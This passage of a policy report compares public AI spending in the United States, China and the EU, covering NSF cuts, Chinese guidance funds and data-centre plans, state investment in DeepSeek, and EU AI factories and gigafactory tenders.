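Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the plans before the House Science Committee on 22 July 2026, a day after he published *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report on reforming federal research. In his *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2026), he argued that the government should favour "the individual scientist over legacy institutions" and support new kinds of research organisation. He wanted fast grants, long grants, and grants that a single reviewer could champion when a proposal was too unusual for a committee. He also wanted researchers to use AI far more, and pointed to more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission. Kovac reported that this money would come from existing agencies, so it is not extra funding that would offset the cuts.

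Kratsios told legislators that NSF was seeing a "real decline" in proposals for groundbreaking work. According to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), he said the government had to be "opinionated" about its priorities, and he named AI, quantum computing, fusion and space among them.

Democrats replied that he was damaging the system he said he wanted to improve. April McClain Delaney of Maryland said that individual scientists could not work without university laboratories and equipment, as MeriTalk reported. She also feared that money would go to people with connections to the administration. Lofgren said the cuts would help China, which was increasing its science spending and recruiting researchers from the United States.

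In his statement, Kratsios doesn't explain why the government should spend so much less. He may be right that the grant system is slow and too cautious, but that is a reason to spend the money differently. To support more unusual ideas, the government could give NSF the same $8.75 billion and change how it chooses proposals. If only 7 per cent of proposals succeed, researchers may well become more cautious about what they propose.

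### Which explanation fits?

Officials may have expected industry to supply the research. MeriTalk described the plan as moving money from universities towards individual researchers and private companies, and NSF hoped that companies would help pay for graduate fellowships in return for students' work on sponsored projects. American companies already spend far more on AI than the government does. This could explain why officials felt safe cutting AI research, but it explains the pattern of the cuts poorly. A government relying on industry should protect the research that companies neglect, yet mathematics and the physical sciences would have lost slightly more than computer science. In its 2026 AI request, NSF made the usual argument against leaving everything to industry, that public research keeps "near-term market forces" from being the only influence on AI's development.

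The administration may also have proposed the cuts because it expects AGI too soon for basic research to matter, but its stated plans suggest otherwise. Kratsios said his reforms would secure American scientific leadership "for generations to come", and the Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Both goals would be odd if officials expected machines to take over research in two years. The requests for military data centres and Energy Department supercomputers do fit that expectation, since someone who thought AGI would arrive in 2028 might sensibly fund processors instead of doctorates. Some officials may hold that view privately, but nobody used it to defend the cuts.

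There is much better evidence that the administration had other reasons for cutting science. It wanted to abolish NSF's directorate for the social sciences and accused NIST of having a "radical climate agenda". In August 2025 the president ordered political appointees to review research grants and told agencies to favour institutions with lower overhead costs. High overheads are a long-standing complaint about universities. NSF was also an easy target, since Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, argues that it has been losing influence in the executive branch for 20 years, even though the appropriations committees kept defending it. If so, AI research faced cuts mainly because it was in agencies the White House wanted to shrink, which would explain why its share of computing research stayed at 36 per cent.

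The remaining possibility is that the White House doesn't care very much about the AI race. It had other reasons to cut universities, but officials who cared a great deal about the race could have exempted AI research. Keeping that research at its 2025 level would have cost about $1.4 billion in 2026, or 3 per cent of what the Pentagon later requested for AI infrastructure. The government could easily have afforded this, so the proposed cut suggests that officials saw little connection between the research and winning. They may not even have known how much AI research their budget contained, because the administration sent it to Congress in May 2025 and the council published its count a year later.

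## How much does the Chinese state spend on AI, and for what?

The Chinese state probably spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, well above the roughly $7 billion visible in American federal accounts. A more exact figure isn't possible because much of the money takes the form of company shares, long-term debt and spending by state-owned firms, and official totals often include private investment that hasn't arrived yet. Most of the state's spending goes to chip factories, data centres and wider use of AI, although state investors have recently put much more into a company that openly aims to build AGI.

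### How a guidance fund works

The Chinese state buys stakes in AI companies mainly through government guidance funds. *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains how they work. Suppose a city wants a 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) AI fund.

1. The city announces 10 billion yuan as its target and sets aside part of that from its own budget, usually 20 to 30 per cent.
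2. It asks other investors for the rest, which officials call "social capital". To attract them, the city may give up its own interest payments or agree to absorb their losses.
3. These investors become limited partners, who supply money and share in the results. A general partner, such as a state investment firm or a hired fund manager, chooses what to buy.
4. The fund buys shares in companies, or invests in smaller "sub-funds" that buy the shares.
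5. Years later the fund tries to sell its shares at a profit and repay its partners.

Much "social capital" comes from state banks and state-owned companies, despite the name. The Big Fund, which invests in semiconductors, is an extreme case. In its first phase the finance ministry held 26 per cent, the investment arm of a state development bank 23 per cent and the state tobacco company 14 per cent. A Chinese commentator quoted by Luong and colleagues found no private investors in that phase. The budget contribution alone can therefore understate the state's role, even when the announced total overstates how much money the fund has.

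In January 2026, three of Shanghai's city funds chose 17 sub-funds to invest in. They planned to put in 4.71 billion yuan of the 22.89 billion the sub-funds would have in all, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). That share, about 21 per cent, is typical. Only six of the 17 sub-funds were for AI, and the others were for chips and medicine.

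Funds often raise less than their targets. By early 2020 Chinese officials had set up 1,741 of them with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised only 4.76 trillion, or 43 per cent. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* cites a newer count by the Chinese data firm Zero2IPO, in which funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, or 62 per cent of their 10.39 trillion target. Investors may not have paid all of the money they promised. Luong and colleagues also found that funds often failed to invest the money they did raise because they could not find suitable companies.

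### Why cities buy the same things

Wang interviewed investors and start-up employees in China and found that money meant for long-term investment comes under pressure to produce quicker results on its way to a company. A national fund may have 15 or 20 years to earn a return, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results from their investments before they move. Many also require companies to bring some of the money back to the local economy.

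Private investors also put pressure on companies. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture deals let the investor demand its money back with interest if the company misses a goal, such as listing on the stock market by a certain date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable and could lose her savings, so she has good reason to sell a product soon rather than spend ten years on basic research.

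Officials also tend to copy one another. When Beijing names a priority industry, cities and provinces set up funds for it to show their loyalty, and private investors follow. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. After the industry ministry endorsed humanoid robots that November, more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. Luong and colleagues quote a financial official who complained in 2016 that every province was "blindly trying" to build a biotechnology industry in the same way.

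The results are better than these stories suggest. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that AI firms with state investment had increased their software output by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, a larger increase than at firms with private investment. But private investors had picked firms that were already producing three times as much software as the state-backed ones, and those firms stayed ahead in total output. Among firms that received both kinds of investment, 71 per cent got the state's first. Private investors may have learned something from the state's choice, or they may just have felt safer investing alongside a government.

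Wang thinks the waste can serve a purpose. About 500 electric vehicle ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 of them later closed. The survivors' costs were low enough to win customers abroad, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Something similar may be happening in AI, where competition among Chinese models cut the price of using them by more than 90 per cent. This is a reasonable way to get cheap AI into every factory, but a poor way to win a race to a threshold, because it divides scarce engineers and processors among many companies doing the same work.

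### The main funds

The largest vehicles overlap, and several pay for much besides AI.

| Vehicle | Size, in billions of yuan | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase one | 138.7 | From 2014 | Committed |
| Big Fund, phase two | 204 | From 2019 | Committed |
| Big Fund, phase three | 344 | From 2024 | Committed |
| National AI fund | 60 | 13 years from 2025 | Committed, from phase three of the Big Fund |
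| National venture capital guidance fund | 100 | 20 years from December 2025 | Central government money, meant to mobilise 1,000 |
| Beijing AI and robotics fund | 100 | 15 years from 2025 | Announced |
| Guangzhou AI fund | 20 | From April 2026 | Launched, with private money still to come |
| Shenzhen AI and robotics fund | 10 | From 2025 | Announced |

Adding the national AI fund to phase three of the Big Fund would count the same money twice. Phase three supplied almost all of the AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan, according to *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (zhangxinyue, 2025), published by the Chinese business site TMTPost. The finance ministry, six large state banks and other state bodies had put that money into the Big Fund a year earlier. Spread over 13 years, the AI fund comes to about 4.6 billion yuan a year, or $640 million.

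The three phases of the Big Fund add up to 687 billion yuan, nearly $100 billion. The fund is meant to build a Chinese semiconductor industry, from chipmaking machines to the factories that use them. That industry's chips are used for AI, but also in phones, cars and missiles, and the first phase began years before ChatGPT. As with the American chip subsidies, some of the money clearly helps AI, but nobody has worked out how much.

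The venture fund has the most ambitious fundraising target. The finance ministry supplied 100 billion yuan by issuing long-term debt, and officials hope that local governments, state companies, banks and private investors will bring the total to 1 trillion, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). The national fund's money goes to three regional funds and then to more than 600 sub-funds. Wang puts the regional funds at roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each, or at most about 140 billion in total. To reach 1 trillion, the sub-funds would need to be at least seven times as large as the regional funds combined. The Shanghai sub-funds were about five times as large as the city's contribution.

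Officials designed the venture fund to avoid some old mistakes. According to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), at least 70 per cent of the fund's money must go to young companies, and no rule forces them to reinvest locally. AI is only one of the fields the fund supports, alongside quantum technology, medicine, aerospace and energy.

The city funds have practical aims too. Song (2026), in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, reports that Guangzhou's government wants the city to become a centre for "vertical" models, which are built for a single industry, such as medicine or shipping. A city government that expected AGI soon would have little reason to specialise in these, since AGI could presumably do the work of them all.

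### Who pays for the computing network?

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. People familiar with the plan said most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, with bank loans and private capital making up the rest. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. The total did not include spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

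If the state paid the whole sum, it would spend 400 billion yuan a year, a little under 0.3 per cent of China's economic output. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent of American output, and no other Chinese AI programme comes as close to that level. But the plan was at an early stage, and Bloomberg's sources did not say exactly how much the state would pay.

The number was also not new. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that in January 2025 officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment in data infrastructure. That was a forecast of investment from all sources, not a commitment of public money.

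In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mostly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That is twice the previous figure, with a different account of who would pay. Securities Times' *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026) reported that the agency's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, attributed the estimate to unnamed institutions. This is a forecast that no legislature has voted on.

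The two accounts may be compatible. Chinese officials often include state-owned companies when they say "enterprises", so the state and its companies could invest Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan while Alibaba, Tencent and others invest the remaining 2 trillion. Neither Bloomberg nor the NDRC has confirmed this, and spending so far suggests that private companies are ahead. State-owned China Mobile invested 15.6 billion yuan in its computing network in the first half of 2026. Tencent's capital expenditure was 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter alone, mainly for data centres and processors, according to CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). State telecoms operators are increasing their computing budgets fast, but it would take about a dozen companies spending at China Mobile's rate to reach 400 billion yuan a year.

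### Why the estimates differ

The most widely repeated figure for Chinese state investment in AI is $184 billion. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* cites it in warning that private investment figures probably understate China's total. The number comes from Beraja and colleagues, who traced what government funds bought between 2000 and 2023. Because most of the money passed through other funds, they followed it down as many as four layers of shareholders to firms that make or sell something.

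Their definition of an AI firm is very broad. They searched the business descriptions in China's company register for words such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "artificial intelligence", and found about 1.4 million firms. State funds had invested in 9,623 of these. A company that installs automated conveyor belts would qualify, and one that lists AI among a dozen possible activities might qualify without doing any AI work. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by another Stanford research centre, overstates the reach of the investment by saying that it went to all 1.4 million firms.

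The $184 billion also covers 24 years, an average of $7.7 billion a year, although state funds invested much more in the later years. Even if they had invested all of it from 2015 onwards, the average would be about $20 billion a year. The funds received shares in return and may since have sold some at a profit. The study stops before the national AI fund and the venture fund began, so it gives little information about the current pace of investment.

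Research estimates are smaller because they cover less. Beraja and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the Chinese government invested up to $10 billion in AI research in 2018, and say that spending has grown rapidly since. They estimate that the government buys another $5.6 billion of AI a year. Much of what China's police and local authorities buy, such as facial recognition, would appear in the purchasing figure but not in any of the fund totals.

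Bank forecasts are larger because they include buildings and hardware. In June 2025 Bank of America forecast that China's capital expenditure on AI would reach as much as $98 billion that year, including up to $56 billion (400 billion yuan) from the government. The government share is the same yearly sum as in the network plan that Bloomberg later described. Such forecasts depend heavily on whether the bank counts state-owned telecoms companies as part of the government. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing instead grouped the three state operators with the big technology companies, and expected the group to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. Adding the two forecasts would probably count the operators' data centres twice.

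| Measure | Sum | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI research | Up to $10 billion | 2018 | Equity, purchases, data centres |
| Government purchases of AI | $5.6 billion a year | Recent average | Research, equity |
| State funds' investments in AI firms | $184 billion | 2000–2023 | Research grants, purchases, recent funds |
| Bank of America's forecast for the government | Up to $56 billion | 2025 | Research salaries and grants |

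China's entire budget for science and technology in 2025 was 1.24 trillion yuan, about $170 billion. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) lists this figure under government spending on AI, but it also covers physics, crop research and everything else, so it does not belong in the table. AI's share of ordinary science funding can be quite small. Luong (2024) told the USCC that the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which had about $6 billion for basic research in 2023, was planning to fund six basic research projects on generative AI.

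### What does Beijing want AI for?

Official plans mostly describe AI as a tool for the whole economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to combine AI with science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The council wanted new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country can meet targets like these with models a year behind the best, provided they are cheap and useful.

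The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, continues in the same direction. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's leadership called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. The phrase sounds like a reference to decisive advantage when it is quoted without the mention of industrial applications.

The planners also treat computing power as one utility among several. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), the leadership put it in a programme called the "six networks" in April 2026, with water, electricity, telecommunications, logistics and underground pipes such as gas mains and drains. Over the five years, the NDRC expects about 5 trillion yuan of investment in the pipes and more than 5 trillion in the power grid, against 4 trillion in computing.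 These totals include company money, so they are only a rough guide to the government's own priorities. Still, it would be strange for a state racing towards permanent dominance through AI to make computing part of a construction programme meant to raise domestic demand, and to expect more investment in pipes than in computing.

The NDRC does want better models. At the same press conference in July, Jiang Yi put research first among the agency's next steps for AI, naming the basic theory of large models, more efficient training, and agents. He then promised test centres for new applications, help for young companies and faster work on an AI law. He said AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily. The research he listed would help with both building AGI and making cheaper customer service agents.

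### The case that China is racing

People who think China's government is more ambitious have several kinds of evidence. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, said in April 2023 that China should "attach importance" to general AI. The next month, Beijing's city government published measures to promote it, including shared computing power and better training data. The two Beijing institutes that SCSP named in its memo to President Trump openly pursue AGI.

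The Chinese phrase in these documents, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many subjects. The city's measures also covered uses in medicine, finance and government services, which fits the second meaning. The institutes are stronger evidence of interest in AGI, because their researchers do want machines with human-like general intelligence. But a state that pays for many kinds of research will usually fund some with very ambitious aims.

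Company leaders speak much more plainly. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Executives raising money have good reason to make big promises, but Liang had built his company around AGI before he took outside investment.

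The state is now paying for more of DeepSeek's work. In the company's first funding round, state investors supplied about 2 per cent of the money. The national AI fund received roughly 0.28 per cent of the company, as Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported in July. By October DeepSeek had raised another 105.5 billion yuan (almost $16 billion), with about 27 per cent coming from the state, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing The Information. The state's contribution was therefore about 28 billion yuan, nearly half the size of the whole national AI fund.

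The Chinese state's investment in DeepSeek is the strongest financial evidence that it is willing to back an attempt at AGI. But private investors, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, supplied nearly three-quarters of DeepSeek's money, and the state may only want a share of the profits or some influence over a firm that has become a national symbol. State investors have also backed DeepSeek's rivals. Fortune (2026) describes rounds of about $700 million each for Moonshot and StepFun, with money from government bodies and state-backed companies, as bets on national champions.

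China could also promote wide use of AI while racing to AGI. Leaders who privately expected AGI might still want factories and hospitals to adopt AI first, to earn money, gather data and train workers. Wide use could even make a lead permanent, as in Sytsma's model. But the visible evidence favours the CNAS researchers' view that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not at the top. DeepSeek still depends mainly on private investors, and the state's own targets are for how widely AI is used.

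### What money cannot buy

American export controls keep China from buying the best chips, and Chinese factories cannot yet make replacements in the same numbers. A country that was behind and believed AI confers decisive advantage would normally be expected to spend heavily, but these limits make China's budget a less reliable guide to what it believes.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for each unit of power. Spending another billion yuan on buildings and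 power lines at Horinger would not solve either problem.

Xinhua reported that China had 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity for AI nationwide in June 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. One exaflop is a quintillion operations a second. An Nvidia H100 performs about a thousandth of that in the number format commonly used for training, so the national total would equal roughly 2.2 million H100s if the official count uses the same format. That would be about a twelfth of the 27 million that Berg and Ho imagined for an American Manhattan Project by the end of 2027, and China's processors are spread across many sites and users.

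Money can help over a longer period by paying for chip factories, as the Big Fund does. This may be the most sensible way for China to spend, whatever its leaders believe about AGI, because data centres are useless without processors and a factory that makes good ones would still be valuable if AGI never came. But this approach is slow, and China is still short of advanced chips after paying for the Big Fund since 2014.

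The network plan suggests that officials are willing to wait. Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including the AI chips. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a processor about a generation behind its best, but shipments had not begun by June. Bloomberg took this as a sign that Beijing was growing more confident in local hardware. If Chinese leaders expected someone to win permanent dominance within two or three years, they would have good reason to buy every H200 they could get and worry about self-sufficiency later. Holding back makes more sense if they expect a long contest or fear that Washington will later cut off the supply.

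### Too many data centres

Local governments and companies have built too many data centres despite the chip shortage. They proposed more than 500 between 2023 and 2024, Wang writes. Many have since been idle or have run at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. China can have both idle data centres and a shortage of computing power because a small site with a mix of older chips, far from its customers, is of little use to a company training a frontier model.

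Beijing has complained about this repeatedly. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He has also called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, as part of a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for companies competing ever harder for shrinking profits. A year later Jiang Yi warned that local governments must not all rush to build computing networks, and that supply should match demand. The NDRC has made approval for new data centres harder to get.

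The five-year plan is meant to get more out of the chips China already has. According to Schaefer's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the plan would pool computing power nationally, send work to underused data centres and stop local officials from wasting money on badly planned ones. She sees this as a response to American export controls.

These policies could support either view of China's aims. A government trying to win an AI race would stop cities from scattering scarce processors across hundreds of sites, but it would also gather them in a few very large clusters, because training a frontier model needs thousands of chips working closely together. Linking distant data centres is better suited to running finished models for many customers. By September, the national computing platform had more than 10,000 business users.

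Wang reports that many people in the industry doubt Beijing will enforce its warnings, because the price wars that ruin investors also spread AI through the economy. Construction has continued, and in the first seven months of 2026 China had more than 150 data-centre projects worth at least 100 million yuan each. In August, Inner Mongolia alone signed agreements for 13 computing projects with a planned investment of 136 billion yuan, more than twice the size of the national AI fund.

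## What do the EU's AI programmes pay for?

The EU's AI programmes pay mainly for research grants, public supercomputers and advance orders for computing time in data centres that companies have not yet built. The EU budget probably supplies €2 billion to €2.5 billion a year, although the best-known European figure is €200 billion.

### The €200 billion announcement

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the EU's executive, the European Commission, launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) lists only one component of the €200 billion, a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites.

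She said in her speech that a group of companies and investors, the EU AI Champions Initiative, had pledged €150 billion over five years, and that InvestAI would add €50 billion, including the €20 billion for gigafactories. Three-quarters of the €200 billion total was private money, some of which the investors would probably have spent in Europe anyway. The Commission did not say how much of the other €50 billion would come from the EU budget, member states or more private investors.

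The Commission said the EU's own share would initially come from existing programmes: Horizon Europe, which pays for research; Digital Europe, which helps get digital technology into use; and InvestEU, which guarantees investments. Member states could also contribute from their cohesion funds, which are meant mostly for poorer regions. The Commission did not say in the announcement how much it would redirect.

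### AI factories

An AI factory is a public supercomputer suited to training AI, with staff who help researchers and small companies use it. The EU and participating countries buy these machines together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. By July 2026 EuroHPC was overseeing 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

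The EU and its member states are investing about €10 billion in the AI factories between 2021 and 2027, or €1.4 billion a year. In 2025 the Commission called this "the largest public investment in AI in the world". That claim is hard to defend, because Chinese state funds had probably invested more in AI firms by 2023, even if AI firms are defined narrowly.

The factories exist, unlike most of what the Commission has announced. JUPITER, in Germany, is one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. EuroHPC's July announcement also listed France's Alice Recoque as "already deployed", but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives the machine's arrival date as 2027.

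### What a gigafactory is, and who would pay

The largest AI factory has about 25,000 advanced processors, and a gigafactory would have three or four times as many. The Commission first planned four sites, then three to five, and now up to seven. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four medium sites with at least 75,000 processors each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000.

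If each of those processors were as powerful as five Nvidia H100s, a generous assumption for the chips now on sale, the seven sites together would equal 3 million H100s. That is about a ninth of what Berg and Ho imagined for an American Manhattan Project. It is more than China's estimated total in June 2026, but China's capacity was growing fast and the European sites would not open before 2028.

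The plan's cost has grown with the number of sites, from €20 billion to €30 billion.

| Source of money | Sum | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | €1 billion | Committed |
| EU budget from 2028 | €4 billion | Depends on the next long-term budget |
| Member states | About €5 billion | Partly pledged |
| Private investors | At least €20 billion | Hoped for |

The firm EU commitment is about 3 per cent of the total. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, a medium site can receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million more in a second. If the large sites share the rest, each could get about €200 million in the first phase and €800 million in the second.

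None of this money would pay for construction in advance. An EU regulation adopted in early 2026 allowed public authorities either to contribute to the cost of the computers or to promise to buy time on them, and the tender uses the second method. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU may promise to buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must promise at least as much.

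For example, if a large site needed €4 billion of computing equipment, the EU could promise to buy up to €680 million of computing time. If the states matched that, the operator would have €1.36 billion of guaranteed sales to show its bank, but it would still have to raise the whole €4 billion first. If it never finished the site, the EU and the states would have no computing time to buy. The states risk even less at the start, because EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* says a country transfers no money if EuroHPC selects no site there.

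This is a careful way to spend public money. A state that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage would be more likely to pay in advance and accept that some sites would fail.

### No site chosen yet

By early December 2026 EuroHPC had not selected any gigafactories, so none was under construction with this money. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in mid-2025, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). The tender opened on 30 July 2026, and EuroHPC later moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived. That alone is weak evidence of low interest, because companies often submit large bids at the last minute.

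In November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants their sites operating within 18 months, so the Commission's target of mid-2028 leaves almost no room for delay.

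Some consortia still want to build gigafactories. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies have proposed one spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at Sines, on its coast. In Germany, however, Vodafone and the web-hosting company Ionos have left a consortium led by the builder Hochtief, according to Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026).

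Tim Höttges, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, said his investors could not finance a gigafactory on the tender's terms. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Höttges complained that companies had expected public customers to fill 30 to 35 per cent of a site, but the terms amounted to 10 to 15 per cent at most. Operators would also have to hold 60 per cent of their capacity for the public sector, and idle processors are expensive.

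He was bargaining in public, so the figures may be pessimistic, but his company's other plans support him. In February 2026, Deutsche Telekom opened a smaller AI site in Munich for about €1 billion. It has sold all the capacity and is spending almost €250 million more to double the number of chips. European companies evidently want computing power, but it is much less clear whether they want enough to fill seven gigafactories. The tender allows American cloud companies to be major customers in case they don't.

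### Research grants and the auditors' complaints

The EU's support for AI research is older and better documented. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examined this support up to 2022 by searching the titles of funded projects for terms such as "machine learning". This method misses projects that use AI but don't mention it in their titles.

| Period | EU money for AI research and deployment | Average per year | Target for the period |
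|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | €1.4 billion | €0.47 billion | €1.5 billion |
| 2021–2022 | €1.4 billion | €0.7 billion | €2 billion |

These are grants the Commission had signed, which researchers would have spent over several years. Of the €1.4 billion for 2021 and 2022, about €1 billion came from Horizon Europe and €200 million from Digital Europe. The shortfall was mostly administrative, because the EU adopted Horizon Europe late and signed very few AI grants in 2021.

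More broadly, the auditors complained that the Commission had no system for tracking the results of AI projects and could not tell how much national governments were contributing to the EU's targets. In 2018 the Commission had planned €1.5 billion for places where companies could test AI products, but by the time of the audit it had committed only €111 million. The auditors also checked 20 companies supported by a scheme to invest in AI and blockchain start-ups. They found that 60 per cent had not shown any breakthrough in AI and about half were based outside the EU.

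Europe's public and private investment in AI exceeded the Commission's target for 2018 to 2020, but the gap between European and US investment more than doubled in the same period. The Commission set the target in 2018 and never raised it. Governments that thought they were in a race would presumably have adjusted their spending in response to their rivals'.

In a mild follow-up in November 2024, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed that AI projects needed measurable targets but did not want the targets to burden member states or the companies receiving grants.

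Spending has grown since the audit. In October 2025 the Commission said it wanted to double Horizon Europe's yearly investment in AI to more than €3 billion, which implies it was about €1.5 billion. Digital Europe has €2.1 billion for AI over seven years, or €300 million a year. If the EU pays half the cost of the AI factories, that adds €700 million a year. The total is about €2.5 billion a year, but this counts some money twice because both programmes help pay for the factories.

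National governments also fund AI, in addition to the EU's programmes. Germany announced €5 billion for 2019 to 2025, and France €1.5 billion for 2022 to 2025. Together, these plans average about €1.1 billion a year. With Horizon Europe's €1.5 billion, the total is €2.6 billion, or about $3 billion, from one EU programme and only two of the 27 member states. The US government's AI research budget was $4.2 billion in 2025. These figures mix announcements with estimates, but they suggest that Europe lags much further behind the US in private investment than in public research.

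### Getting companies to use AI

The Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, has about €1 billion in funding, again from existing programmes. It is meant to get AI into hospitals, factories, farms and public offices, and it encourages organisations to consider AI first when solving problems. This matches an older target of having 75 per cent of European firms use AI by 2030, up from 8 per cent in 2021. Like China's AI Plus initiative, the strategy makes sense whether or not Europe builds a frontier model.

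Much larger sums may follow. In July 2025 the Commission proposed an EU budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, including €175 billion for Horizon Europe and €51.5 billion for "digital leadership" within a new competitiveness fund. Only an unspecified part of each would go to AI. The long-term budget needs unanimous agreement from national governments and the consent of the European Parliament, so these figures could change.

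### What became of a "CERN for AI"?

CERN is a laboratory near Geneva where European countries share the cost of particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has wanted something similar for AI since 2018. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, later estimated that one version would cost roughly €30 to €35 billion over its first three years. It would have been a serious attempt to compete with the leading AI developers, through a single institution with enough computing power to train its own models.

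The gigafactories have little in common with CERN, although von der Leyen called them "akin to a CERN for AI". Up to seven separate consortia would run them as businesses and sell computing time to whoever needed it, while CERN's members own its machines and decide together how to use them.

The closest thing to the researchers' idea is RAISE, a network for using AI in science that the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025. It began with €107 million from Horizon Europe, about a third of one per cent of the think tank's estimate. RAISE connects existing laboratories and helps them get data and computing time. It may be very useful to scientists, but its budget is too small to train a frontier model.

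### France and the United Kingdom

National leaders have announced even larger sums, with an even smaller share of public money. Just before the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France and compared it to Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project. Nearly all of the French money was private or foreign. The Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion, and the United Arab Emirates €30 billion to €50 billion. France's own AI strategy for 2022 to 2025 came to €1.5 billion, less than 2 per cent of the total Macron announced.

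The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, has followed a similar pattern. In 2025 the government set aside about £2 billion over several years for its AI plan, much of it for public computing, and up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. That September it announced that American technology companies would invest £31 billion. In its plan, the government says Britain should be an "AI maker" as well as an "AI taker", but most of the planned data centres would belong to Microsoft and other American firms.

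Britain spends more than most countries on understanding frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities, had a budget of about £66 million in 2025. The White House requested $27 million for its American counterpart, CAISI, for 2027, which is roughly a third as much, although the American economy is about eight times as large. Britain seems to take very powerful AI seriously without trying to be the first to build it.

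### Sovereignty more than dominance

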